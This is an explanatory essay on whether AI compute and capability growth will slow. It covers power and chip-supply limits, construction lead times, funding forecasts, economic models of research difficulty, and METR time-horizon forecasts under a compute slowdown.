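AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. If computing power grows 2.5-fold and computation per watt rises by a third each year, power demand grows about 1.9-fold annually. At that rate, demand starting at 30 gigawatts would match the world's current average electricity generation, about 3,500 gigawatts, in less than eight years. Like spending, power use therefore can't keep growing at its present rate for another decade without an enormous expansion of supply.

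Local shortages come much sooner. Epoch AI notes that large US power plants, of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have historically taken two to six years to build. Few sites already have a big grid connection and the necessary permits. Developers can get round this by spreading their computing over several sites. Anthropic's programme uses five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts, which separate project companies are building at the same time. But several small sites don't substitute perfectly for a large one, because a single training job has to run across long distances. Developers have so far demonstrated this only at scales below the largest runs.

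Epoch AI found that the main bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. Manufacturers have expanded quickly since then. By March 2026, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had been growing 4.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters. Demand has grown too, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent in early 2026. Once AI has taken up the spare capacity in existing chip factories, further growth will depend on new ones, which take years to build.

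### Construction times and the lead-time model

A project's lead time is the time between planning it and putting its results to use. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that lead times get longer as AI projects get bigger, and that this alone would slow the growth of compute.

1. Investors don't know how much a far larger system will earn. They won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they expand in stages and look at the returns from each stage before they pay for the next.
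2. They can't judge the returns until the new computing power is in use, so each stage lasts at least as long as its lead time.
3. Larger stages require things that take longer to obtain. A small developer can rent chips almost immediately, but a very large one needs new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories.
4. The wait between stages therefore lengthens as the total grows, and growth slows.

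Epoch AI's estimates of these lead times run from almost nothing to nearly five years.

| What the developer has to do | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
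| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI derives its figure of about one extra year per tenfold increase from this rise. The figure rests on six rough estimates, some based on only a few projects.

Epoch AI then applied the figure to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that rate held, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Accounting for lengthening lead times, Epoch AI put the date at around 2035.

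A simple version of the calculation gives both dates. Suppose that compute is worth $15 billion in mid-2025 and grows 2.2-fold in each round of investment. If every round takes one year, compute passes $1 trillion after 5.3 years, in late 2030. If instead the first round takes one year and rounds lengthen by one year for each tenfold rise in the total, compute reaches $33 billion after 1 year, $73 billion after 2.3, $160 billion after 4.0, $351 billion after 6.1 and $773 billion after 8.4. It passes $1 trillion after 9.3 years, in late 2034.

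In this version, each round takes about four months longer than the one before. Growth slows from 2.2-fold a year at the start to about 1.3-fold a year at a trillion dollars, and the rate keeps falling towards zero. The path is therefore sub-exponential, but it has no ceiling. Like the earlier example in which successive doublings took one, two, three years and so on, it eventually overtakes regular growth with any damping coefficient above zero.

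However, this result depends on lead times increasing forever, and Epoch AI's estimates stop at $300 billion. If lead times stopped increasing at five years, compute would then grow 2.2-fold every five years, or about 17 per cent a year, which is a slower exponential. Investors who had to wait five years might also expand by more each time. If they expanded tenfold, growth would settle at 58 per cent a year. The lead-time argument therefore supports a slowdown, but not a particular kind of slowdown.

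The dates are also sensitive to the inputs. Elsewhere in its essay, Epoch AI says that lead times might increase by four months per tenfold rise "instead of 8 months", although its main figure is a year. In the simple version, eight months would bring the trillion-dollar date forward to mid-2033, and four months to early 2032. The starting rate matters at least as much. OpenAI's compute spending has since tripled each year. If its stock of compute grew at that rate in each round, it would pass a trillion dollars in late 2031 even with the full one-year penalty, and in 2029 without it.

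Construction since 2025 hasn't settled the matter. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, which agrees with the estimates in the table. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, one of the essay's examples, has gone faster than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI first estimated a lead time of four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about three years after the project began. But Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than the $50 billion it had forecast, because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, 聯合新聞網 reported.

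The computing power of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but this growth may pause for a while. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, when it expects growth to return to the trend as Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids open. If Hyperion opens on time, growth from August 2024 to January 2028 will have averaged about threefold a year, slightly below the present trend. Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early completion.

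### Forecasts of a slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, also predicts that compute growth will slow, but because of limited funding rather than construction time. The system that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abilene, Texas, for 2026 would have about 160 times the computing power of the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. Computation per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and most of the rest comes from higher spending. The Abilene system would cost $22 to $28 billion. If costs kept rising 2.35-fold a year, its successor in 2028 would cost $140 billion, which Nesov calls borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thinks can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

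If spending stops rising at that point, compute will grow only as fast as computation per dollar. Nesov calculates that training systems will become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. Growth would still be exponential after that, but at 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

A small change in the later growth rate moves the date of the second 2,000-fold increase by several years. At Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49 per cent a year, that increase would take 19 years. A commenter on the essay instead estimated growth from the supply of chips. For the following three years, the commenter estimated that computing power per unit of chip area would grow 1.35-fold a year, chip production for AI 1.65-fold and the largest run's share of those chips 1.5-fold. Together these give about 3.4-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. Later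 the share would stop rising, production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chips would improve 1.2-fold. At the combined rate of 1.56-fold a year, the second increase would take 17 years.

The same commenter suggested that Nesov had overlooked falling profit margins, since chip makers would probably have to cut prices if investment slowed. Nesov replied that lower margins could save buyers at most about 60 per cent of a system's cost. This saving would shorten the 22 years by about 2.8 years. It might also come before 2030, which would sharpen the contrast with the following decades.

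Nesov's forecast of a slowdown can't be tested until the end of the decade, but his account of the years before it can be tested sooner. Epoch AI expected the Abilene site to reach the computing power of about a million H100s in November 2026, roughly as Nesov had assumed. His system for 2028 would need the equivalent of about 15 million H100s. Hyperion, the largest site due by January 2028, would have a quarter of that, so a developer would have to link several sites or expand one very quickly.

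AI companies have more money to spend than Nesov expected in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute spending three- and fourfold a year, compared with the 2.35-fold growth in his calculation. If their combined revenue tripled annually for two more years, it would exceed $900 billion a year, and his $770 billion system might be affordable. If revenue growth slows sharply before then, his date looks about right. Their revenue in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence about his forecast than the current construction boom, which companies are partly funding with debt.

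Epoch AI's publications differ in emphasis. The 2025 essay on lead times says that compute scaling will probably slow down soon, while the dashboard of November 2026 says that present trends "appear set to continue through 2030". These statements differ partly because the essay covers a developer's whole stock of compute, while the dashboard covers training runs, chips and data centres. The May 2026 essay takes a position in between, predicting that the leading developers' compute growth will slow within a few years unless they come to dominate the industry. But it argues that there is no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, because chips would keep improving and even flat spending would add to the stock of compute for years.

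New chip designs are another reason to expect continued growth. Peak speed, the basis of most figures for computing power, leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured by peak speed had grown 2.6-fold. Useful capacity can therefore grow faster than the usual measure of computing power. However, this gain is in running AI systems and may not carry over to training them. The figures also cover only one year, and designers can't keep removing the same bottleneck.

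Growth in total AI computing capacity, the usual measure, has already slowed a little. Epoch AI had estimated that capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but in the most recent year it grew 2.6-fold. Both rates are far above what cheaper computation alone could support, so most of the slowdown Nesov predicts would still be to come.

### The speed-of-light limit

Even if engineers and investors overcame all of these obstacles, exponential hardware growth would eventually run into the cubic limit that Bostrom noted in 1998. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* derives this limit from the volume of space a civilisation can reach in time t. That volume is at most 4πc³t³/3, the volume of a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light.

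Applying this to computers also requires a limit on how much computing fits into a given volume. Physics appears to provide one for information storage. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits a system of one kilogram and one metre to about 10⁴³ bits. Because this limit is finite, hardware can't grow faster than the available space in the long run.

Growth proportional to the cube of time is regular growth with a damping coefficient of one third. Each doubling requires the total elapsed time to increase by 26 per cent. A civilisation that had been expanding at the speed of light for a thousand years would need another 260 years to double its resources.

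This limit would not affect hardware growth this century, because other limits would stop the current trend first. If AI's power use started at 30 gigawatts and kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about sixty years. By then, light that left Earth at the start would have reached only the nearest few hundred to few thousand stars.

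## Harder improvements with hardware still growing exponentially

Even if none of these limits binds yet and computing power keeps growing exponentially, AI progress could slow as improvements become harder to make. In the standard economic model of research, rising difficulty lowers the growth rate, but growth remains exponential. Growth becomes sub-exponential only if difficulty rises more steeply than in that model, and researchers disagree about which case the historical evidence supports.

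### The standard model of research

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair an earlier theory. It implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, but research effort in rich countries had risen enormously without any such acceleration. In Jones's version, progress can become harder as technology advances:

speed at which A rises = α · A^(1−β) · S^λ

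A is the level of technology. For AI, it can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a given amount of compute achieves. S is the research input, which includes compute for experiments, so hardware growth affects A through S. The constant α only sets the units.

The crowding exponent, λ, measures how much progress speeds up when the research input increases. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the speed by only 41 per cent, for instance because research teams duplicate one another's work.

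The difficulty exponent, β, describes what happens as A rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

g = α · S^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a fixed research input always produces the same percentage gain. If β is 1, it always produces the same absolute gain, so the percentage gain halves with every doubling of A. If β is between 0 and 1, absolute gains get larger as A grows while percentage gains get smaller, and if β is above 1, both get smaller.

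If research input is fixed, this is the equation for regular growth, with β as the damping coefficient. Growth is then sub-exponential for any β above zero, but it has no ceiling. This result changes if research input grows exponentially.

### Why growth settles at a constant rate

Let S grow at a constant rate s, with continuous compounding.

1. S^λ, the numerator of the growth rate, grows at the rate λs.
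2. A^β, the denominator, grows at the rate βg, because A itself grows at the rate g.
3. The growth rate g therefore changes at a proportional rate of λs − βg.
4. If g is above λs/β, difficulty rises faster than the input can compensate, and g falls. If g is below λs/β, the input outpaces difficulty, and g rises.

In both cases g settles at λs/β. Difficulty rises only when A does, so it rises more slowly when progress slows. It therefore can't grow faster than the research input for long.

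For example, suppose the research input doubles every year and λ is 1. If β is 1, A also doubles every year and grows 1,024-fold in a decade. If β is 2, A doubles every two years and grows 32-fold in a decade. Doubling β halves the growth rate, but growth is still exponential. Halving λ would have the same effect on the long-run rate.

The adjustment takes time. Suppose A has been doubling every year and β suddenly rises from 1 to 2, without any immediate change in the growth rate. Growth falls from 1 doubling a year to 0.67 after one year, 0.57 after two and 0.51 after five. An observer could easily mistake those years for the start of sub-exponential growth, although A is only moving to slower exponential growth.

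A one-off increase in difficulty has a smaller effect. If every improvement suddenly took twice as much research input, but β stayed the same, growth would slow for a while and then return to its old rate. Since the input doubles every year, A would end up about a year behind its previous path.

In Jones's model, one of those mentioned earlier, long-run growth depends on population growth, which limits the supply of researchers. Compute can grow much faster than population, at least for a time, and it also contributes directly to AI capability. Effective compute is A multiplied by C, so its growth rate is the growth rate of C plus λs/β. If compute and the research input both grow 2.5-fold a year and λ/β is one half, A grows about 1.6-fold a year and effective compute about fourfold.

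### When exponential inputs are not enough

The standard model assumes that every doubling of A makes further progress harder by the same factor. Difficulty might instead rise exponentially with the level reached. Suppose that the effort needed to gain one more point of capability doubles every ten points. A developer whose research input doubles every year then gains ten points a year (again with λ at 1). A system that starts at 100 points grows by 10 per cent in the first year, but ten years later it is at 200 points and grows by only 5 per cent a year.

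In general, if the effort per point rises in proportion to e^(kA), A rises by λs/k a year, so progress is linear even though the input grows exponentially. With a fixed input, each further ten points would take twice as long as the last ten, because the effort per point doubles every ten points. That effort grows by a factor of about a thousand between 100 and 200 points, and by a further factor of about a million between 200 and 400.

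A milder possibility is that β rises slowly, so that each 1 per cent rise in A adds more difficulty than the last. Growth then follows a falling target, λs/β. If β starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 a year while the research input doubles annually, growth falls from 1 doubling a year to 0.54 after ten years and 0.35 after twenty. In the long run this is regular growth with a damping coefficient of about 0.14, and A rises roughly as the seventh power of time.

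If β doubled every ten years, the growth rate would eventually halve every ten years, as on a Gompertz path. A would then have a ceiling and could double only about sixteen times in all.

The next table compares four cases. In each, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a pace of one doubling a year, the research input doubles every year, and λ is 1.

| How difficulty rises | A in year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Long-run growth |
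|---|---|---|---|---|
| β stays at 1 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | Exponential, doubling every year |
| β stays at 2 | 45 | 1,450 | 47 million | Exponential, doubling every two years |
| β starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 a year | 190 | 3,700 | 540,000 | About the seventh power of time |
| Effort per unit doubles with every extra 0.69 of A | 7.9 | 15 | 36 | Straight line |

After twenty years, the path with rising β is still ahead of the path where β stays at 2, even though its β has reached 3. By year 50, it is almost 90 times lower than the constant-β path. Two decades of data could therefore mislead us about which path is better in the long run. If research input also slowed, even a constant β would no longer guarantee exponential growth.

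### How much harder ideas have become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a fixed research effort can sustain exponential growth by comparing growth with research effort in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, a ratio that would stay constant if β were 0. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average pay of graduates.

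The eighteen-fold fall in semiconductor productivity mentioned earlier comes from this study. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, in line with Moore's law. They added up the R&D of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and found that research effort had risen eighteen-fold. Because they assumed constant growth, this means productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year.

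The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. It was eight-fold counting only the share of each company's R&D that its patents linked to semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader count. For Intel alone it was almost 350-fold, but that exaggerates the trend because Intel grew from doing a tiny part of the industry's research in 1971.

The eighteen-fold fall in productivity corresponds to a β of only 0.2, the lowest value above zero in the study. Density grew at 35 per cent a year while productivity fell at about 7 per cent, and 7/35 is 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15 per cent, but the industry completed more than twenty doublings, so the total fall in productivity was large.

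Difficulty rose much faster elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.4 for the US economy since the 1930s, which means that each doubling of productivity took about ten times as much research effort as the one before. Their estimates for corn, soybean and wheat yields ranged from 3.7 to 7.2. One of two measures for cotton gave a negative value, meaning that research became more productive over time.

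All these values assume that λ is 1. Data from a period of steady growth determine only the ratio λ/β, which equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of S. This ratio is about five for Moore's law, so if λ were 0.75, β would be about 0.15, and the model would predict the same long-run growth from the same growth in effort.

A single exponent may also fit some fields badly. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. The estimate of β could therefore be misleadingly low for a field that begins with a run of easy discoveries, and ideas could temporarily seem to get easier to find after researchers discover a new approach.

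### Growth per researcher as a measure of ideas

Dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers assumes that each idea raises A by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that this assumption determines the result. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number. It rose in the second case because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

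The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, found it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and he was not surprised that a doubling from that level took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. The figure of 25 comes from an early draft of the study.

The two ways of counting ideas are consistent. With a β of 0.2, the percentage gain per researcher falls as A^−0.2, while the absolute gain per researcher rises as A^0.8. A slightly more than million-fold increase in A therefore raises the absolute gain per researcher about 70,000-fold, close to the figure that Guzey and colleagues calculated. A researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971 but contributed a much smaller share of the next doubling.

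Bloom and colleagues concede that their unit is "just a convenient definition" and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, they say that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim concerns exponential growth. This answers the objection for the research model, in which exponential growth needs an ever larger research input if β is above zero, however one counts ideas. But the study doesn't support the popular reading that researchers are running out of useful things to discover.

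Guzey and colleagues also doubt the measure of effort. Dividing R&D spending by average pay is meant to allow for differences in talent, but pay varies much less than talent does. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, about 1.2 times the average for men with a degree. If the best engineers later left chip design for software, the industry may have spent eighteen times as much without getting eighteen times the research. That would make the true β lower than 0.2. It would be zero only if talent had declined enough to cancel the whole increase in spending, which is hard to believe.

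Two newer studies cast doubt on the explanation more than on the trend. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) reports that US firms' patents per unit of R&D have risen, while the part of their growth that patents don't explain has declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that R&D has become more effective at raising a firm's productivity, but that new ideas also make rivals' technology obsolete sooner.

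If they are right, part of the apparent rise in difficulty comes from competition between firms rather than a shortage of discoveries. A β estimated from the whole economy would then be a poor guide to AI research, where the relation between effort and technical progress matters more. The estimate for chips is less affected because it uses a technical measure of output, although it still counts the combined spending of rival firms.

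### Did computers become easier to improve?

Bostrom drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the history of computing. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Thorstad quotes, he supposes that a system doubles in capability every 18 months under roughly constant research effort, a rate he calls roughly in line with Moore's law and software advances combined. If every doubling takes the same effort, each point of capability takes half as much effort as it did one doubling earlier, so recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability.

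In the standard model, β is 0 in this case. If the system then did the research itself, and its effort rose in proportion to its capability, growth would be super-exponential and capability would reach infinity at a finite date.

Thorstad replies that research effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's law going came to require eighteen times as much, and he concludes that recalcitrance has risen. Effort per doubling did rise, but Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit of improvement, and the effort per transistor fell more than 60,000-fold. With a β of 0.2, recalcitrance still falls as systems improve, though somewhat more slowly than Bostrom supposed. Correcting his premise of constant effort would therefore not, on its own, remove the explosion from his model.

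Thorstad's other reply therefore matters more. He argues that hardware improvements produced much smaller improvements in capability. Transistor counts in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is the straight-line case described above, with compute as the input.

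From this he infers that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with hardware, exponential growth in intelligence requires super-exponential growth in hardware. This is true only for some relationships between the two. If capability rises with the logarithm of hardware, each doubling of hardware adds a fixed number of points, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in capability. But if capability rises with the square root of hardware, each doubling multiplies capability by 1.41. Capability then grows exponentially at half the rate of hardware, and the 33-million-fold increase in transistors produces a roughly 5,700-fold increase in capability.

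Both relationships are sublinear, but they have opposite implications if hardware keeps growing exponentially. Thorstad notes in a footnote that language models' errors fall as a power of the compute and data used in training, which is closer to the square-root case than to the logarithmic one. However, a fall in prediction error is not itself a measure of intelligence.

### Returns on cognitive investment

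Yudkowsky asked the same question in terms of returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement in intelligence produces. He compared this with a nuclear reactor in which each neutron produces an average of k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes.

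In the "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. An AI system that invests 1,000 units of work in itself gains the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.908 units. If it adds that gain to its original investment, the return rises to 6.915 and barely changes after that, so a self-improving system would stop improving almost at once.

Yudkowsky doubted that one law governs all such returns, and he gave examples on both sides. For a chess program that doesn't change, exponentially more computing power produces linear gains in playing strength. But programmers also improved the software, and by his figures the 2008-era program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power. Measuring hardware alone would miss that improvement, which is a rise in A in the research model.

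He also pointed out that evolution did not take exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans. If returns on brain improvements were logarithmic, each step should have taken many times longer than the last. This is weak evidence about AI research because natural selection works very differently from engineering, and he himself called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

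His point about Moore's law is stronger. Transistor density rises because engineers do research, not because time passes. The historical record shows how fast human engineers made progress, but not how much harder further improvements became. To work that out, we also need to know how much effort they put in. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that Intel's research spending was growing exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. This agrees with the ratio of about five implied by later estimates from Bloom and colleagues.

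### What recent AI results add

Thorstad wrote that exponential growth in computing power had brought linear gains at best on almost any metric, and he invited his opponents to supply a metric with consistent exponential gains. Better candidates exist now than when his article appeared in 2024. One is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The time horizons of the best systems have doubled several times since early 2025, whereas linear progress would have added a fixed number of minutes each year.

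The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has also grown quickly, rising 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August on the figures from You and Bye given earlier. At fivefold a year, training compute would have grown about 2.6-fold in the same seven months.

These results count against Thorstad's claim that gains are linear at best, but not against his weaker claim that capability grows less than proportionally with hardware. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many firms adopt AI, and a small improvement can turn an unreliable tool into one worth buying. The time horizon measures capability more directly, but it depends on METR's choice of tasks. Developers also improved their algorithms and training methods over the same period, so neither trend isolates the effect of hardware. The same progress could also look linear on a different scale of capability.

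The results don't support Bostrom's premise of constant effort either, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute spending far faster than the semiconductor industry increased its research effort between 1971 and 2014.

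## Harder improvements with hardware growth declining

When hardware growth declines and improvements also get harder, AI capability can keep rising indefinitely, but it can't keep rising exponentially unless something else makes up for the lost hardware growth. AI systems that do research might do this. We first assume they contribute nothing, to see how much they would have to make up for.

### Slowing inputs in the research model

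In Jones's model of research, A rises at the speed α · A^(1−β) · S^λ. If the research input S no longer grows exponentially, the long-run path of A can be derived in four steps for any β above zero.

1. If A rises at this speed, then A^β rises at the speed αβ · S^λ, which doesn't depend on A.
2. A^β therefore equals its starting value plus a constant times the sum of S^λ over all the years so far.
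3. If S is constant, this sum is proportional to the elapsed time t, so in the long run A grows as t^(1/β).
4. If S grows as t^p, the sum grows as t^(λp + 1), so A grows as t^((λp + 1)/β).

For example, let λ be 1 and β be 2, and let A start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of one doubling a year. If S follows regular growth with a damping coefficient of 0.2, S eventually rises as the fifth power of time and A as the cube. A reaches 69 after twenty years. It would reach 1,450 if S doubled every year, and about 5 if S did not grow at all.

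Training compute also improves AI capability directly. If it too grows as the fifth power of time, effective compute grows as the eighth power. Growth is fast at first, but a century later each doubling takes about ten years.

If difficulty instead rises exponentially, with effort per unit of A proportional to e^(kA), then e^(kA) rather than A^β rises at a speed proportional to S^λ. If S grows as a power of time, A then grows only as the logarithm of time.

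The table gives the long-run path of A for each combination.

| Research input S | β = 0 | β above 0 | Effort per unit proportional to e^(kA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential at rate s | Super-exponential | Exponential at rate λs/β | Straight line, λs/k a year |
| Slower exponential at rate s/2 | Super-exponential, but slower | Exponential at rate λs/(2β) | Straight line, half as steep |
| Power of time, t^p | Super-exponential | t^((λp + 1)/β) | ((λp + 1)/k) · ln t |
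| Constant | Exponential | t^(1/β) | (1/k) · ln t |

With β above zero, A grows exponentially only if S does, but A has no ceiling on any of these paths. A ceiling would require S to shrink so fast that the sum of S^λ stayed finite. For example, a research programme that lost a tenth of its funding every year would never spend more than ten times its first year's budget in total.

### When capability is the logarithm of accumulated input

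A numerical example illustrates the last column of the table, which is the least favourable case. Capability here is the natural logarithm of the hardware input accumulated since the start, so each further unit of capability requires multiplying accumulated input by about 2.7. The example uses the hardware paths compared earlier, which all start at 1 and initially double in a year, plus one in which hardware doesn't grow.

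| Hardware path | Capability in year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.3 | 14.2 | 35.0 |
| Slower exponential: rate halves after year 5 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 20.1 |
| Regular growth with d = 0.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| Straight line (d = 1) | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Constant | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

In year 20 the exponential path has nearly 1,400 times as much hardware as the path with d = 0.2, but its capability is 14.2 units against 8.2. The gap is small because capability grows with the logarithm of accumulated input. That input differs about 440-fold, less than current hardware, because the two paths were close together in the early years. The natural logarithm of 440 is 6.1, which accounts for the whole gap.

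The gap keeps widening because exponential hardware adds 0.69 units of capability every year, while the yearly gain with d = 0.2 falls to 0.22 units in year 20 and 0.10 in year 50. The slower path needs 68 years to reach the 14.2 units that the exponential path reaches in 20, so a modest gap in capability can mean a delay of 48 years.

Whether six units is a large difference depends on what a unit measures. If units are points on a test, the slower path might not look much worse. If each unit multiplies the length of the tasks an AI system can do by 2.7, six units are a 400-fold difference in task length. The second interpretation suits METR's time horizon, which forecasters usually plot on a logarithmic scale.

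### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the research model to estimate what a compute slowdown would do to time horizons. They made four assumptions:

- The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A times the training compute C.
- A follows Jones's model, and the only research input is compute for experiments. Researchers, human or artificial, play no part.
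- Time horizons and the compute used for research and development (R&D) both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.
- Training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute.

Their derivation starts from the effect of extra compute when algorithms stay the same. The elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute.

1. The growth rate of the time horizon is e times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
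2. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, as in the standard model with exponential inputs.
3. Because the shares are fixed, C and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute. The time horizon therefore grows at e · (1 + λ/β) times that rate.
4. Time horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, so e must have been constant too. This means that the time horizon is a power of effective compute.

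If e stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve that of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues put e at about 0.45 and, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI, λ/β at 0.95. With these values, doubling training compute alone would lengthen the time horizon by 37 per cent. Doubling all R&D compute would eventually lengthen it by 85 per cent, because better algorithms would contribute almost as much as the extra training compute.

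Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, time horizon growth would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

Reallocating compute makes a larger difference. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of R&D compute. On their figures, a developer that raised this share to a fifth would double its training compute and lose only a ninth of its compute for experiments. The time horizon would be about 30 per cent longer in the long run. This would be a one-time gain, as with the other shares that have limits.

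Proportionality also fails as compute growth approaches zero. Step 2 implies that algorithms would stop improving if experimental compute stopped growing, but in the underlying model A would still rise as t^(1/β). Whitfill and colleagues accept the approximation because the growth rate of A adjusts within months when compute grows quickly. With λ at 1 and compute tripling every year, half of the adjustment takes about eight months. If compute grew by only 10 per cent a year, it would take about seven years. The formula is therefore suitable if compute grows at a slower exponential rate, but it underestimates algorithmic progress if compute almost stops growing.

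### Testing the relationship on two model families

If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, then models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The slope should be the same for different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that come in several sizes.

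Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark, spanning a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied between models. When they replaced actual compute with the amount that an ideally balanced training run would have needed for the same result, the R² rose to 0.949.

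The fit is good, but the data are limited. For most of the points, Whitfill and colleagues estimated the time horizon from benchmark scores instead of measuring it on METR's tasks. They measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. Since the algorithms within each family are the same, the test also can't show how much experimental compute improves algorithms, an effect that accounts for nearly half of the predicted growth. The historical trends don't settle this either, because any two quantities that grow exponentially are proportional on a logarithmic scale, whether or not one causes the other.

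A curve that bends downward fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. On this curve, each doubling of compute lengthens the time horizon by a smaller percentage than the last. Taken literally, the fitted formula implies a maximum time horizon, regardless of compute. Two model families are far too little evidence to conclude that there is a maximum, but they leave open whether difficulty rises faster than in the standard model.

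### The forecast and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues based their path for future compute on OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In this projection, growth stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed growth would continue after 2030 at the 2029–2030 rate, so their path is still exponential, but slower.

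AI systems would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. An 80 per cent success rate on those tasks would come seven years late. A 50 per cent success rate on one-week tasks would come only two years late, because AI systems would make most of the progress towards it before the slowdown. With the downward-bending curve, that delay would also be seven years.

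Longer tasks are delayed more, for the same reason that the gap widened in the logarithmic example. If the doubling time rose from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling would take an extra 7 months, and longer tasks require more doublings.

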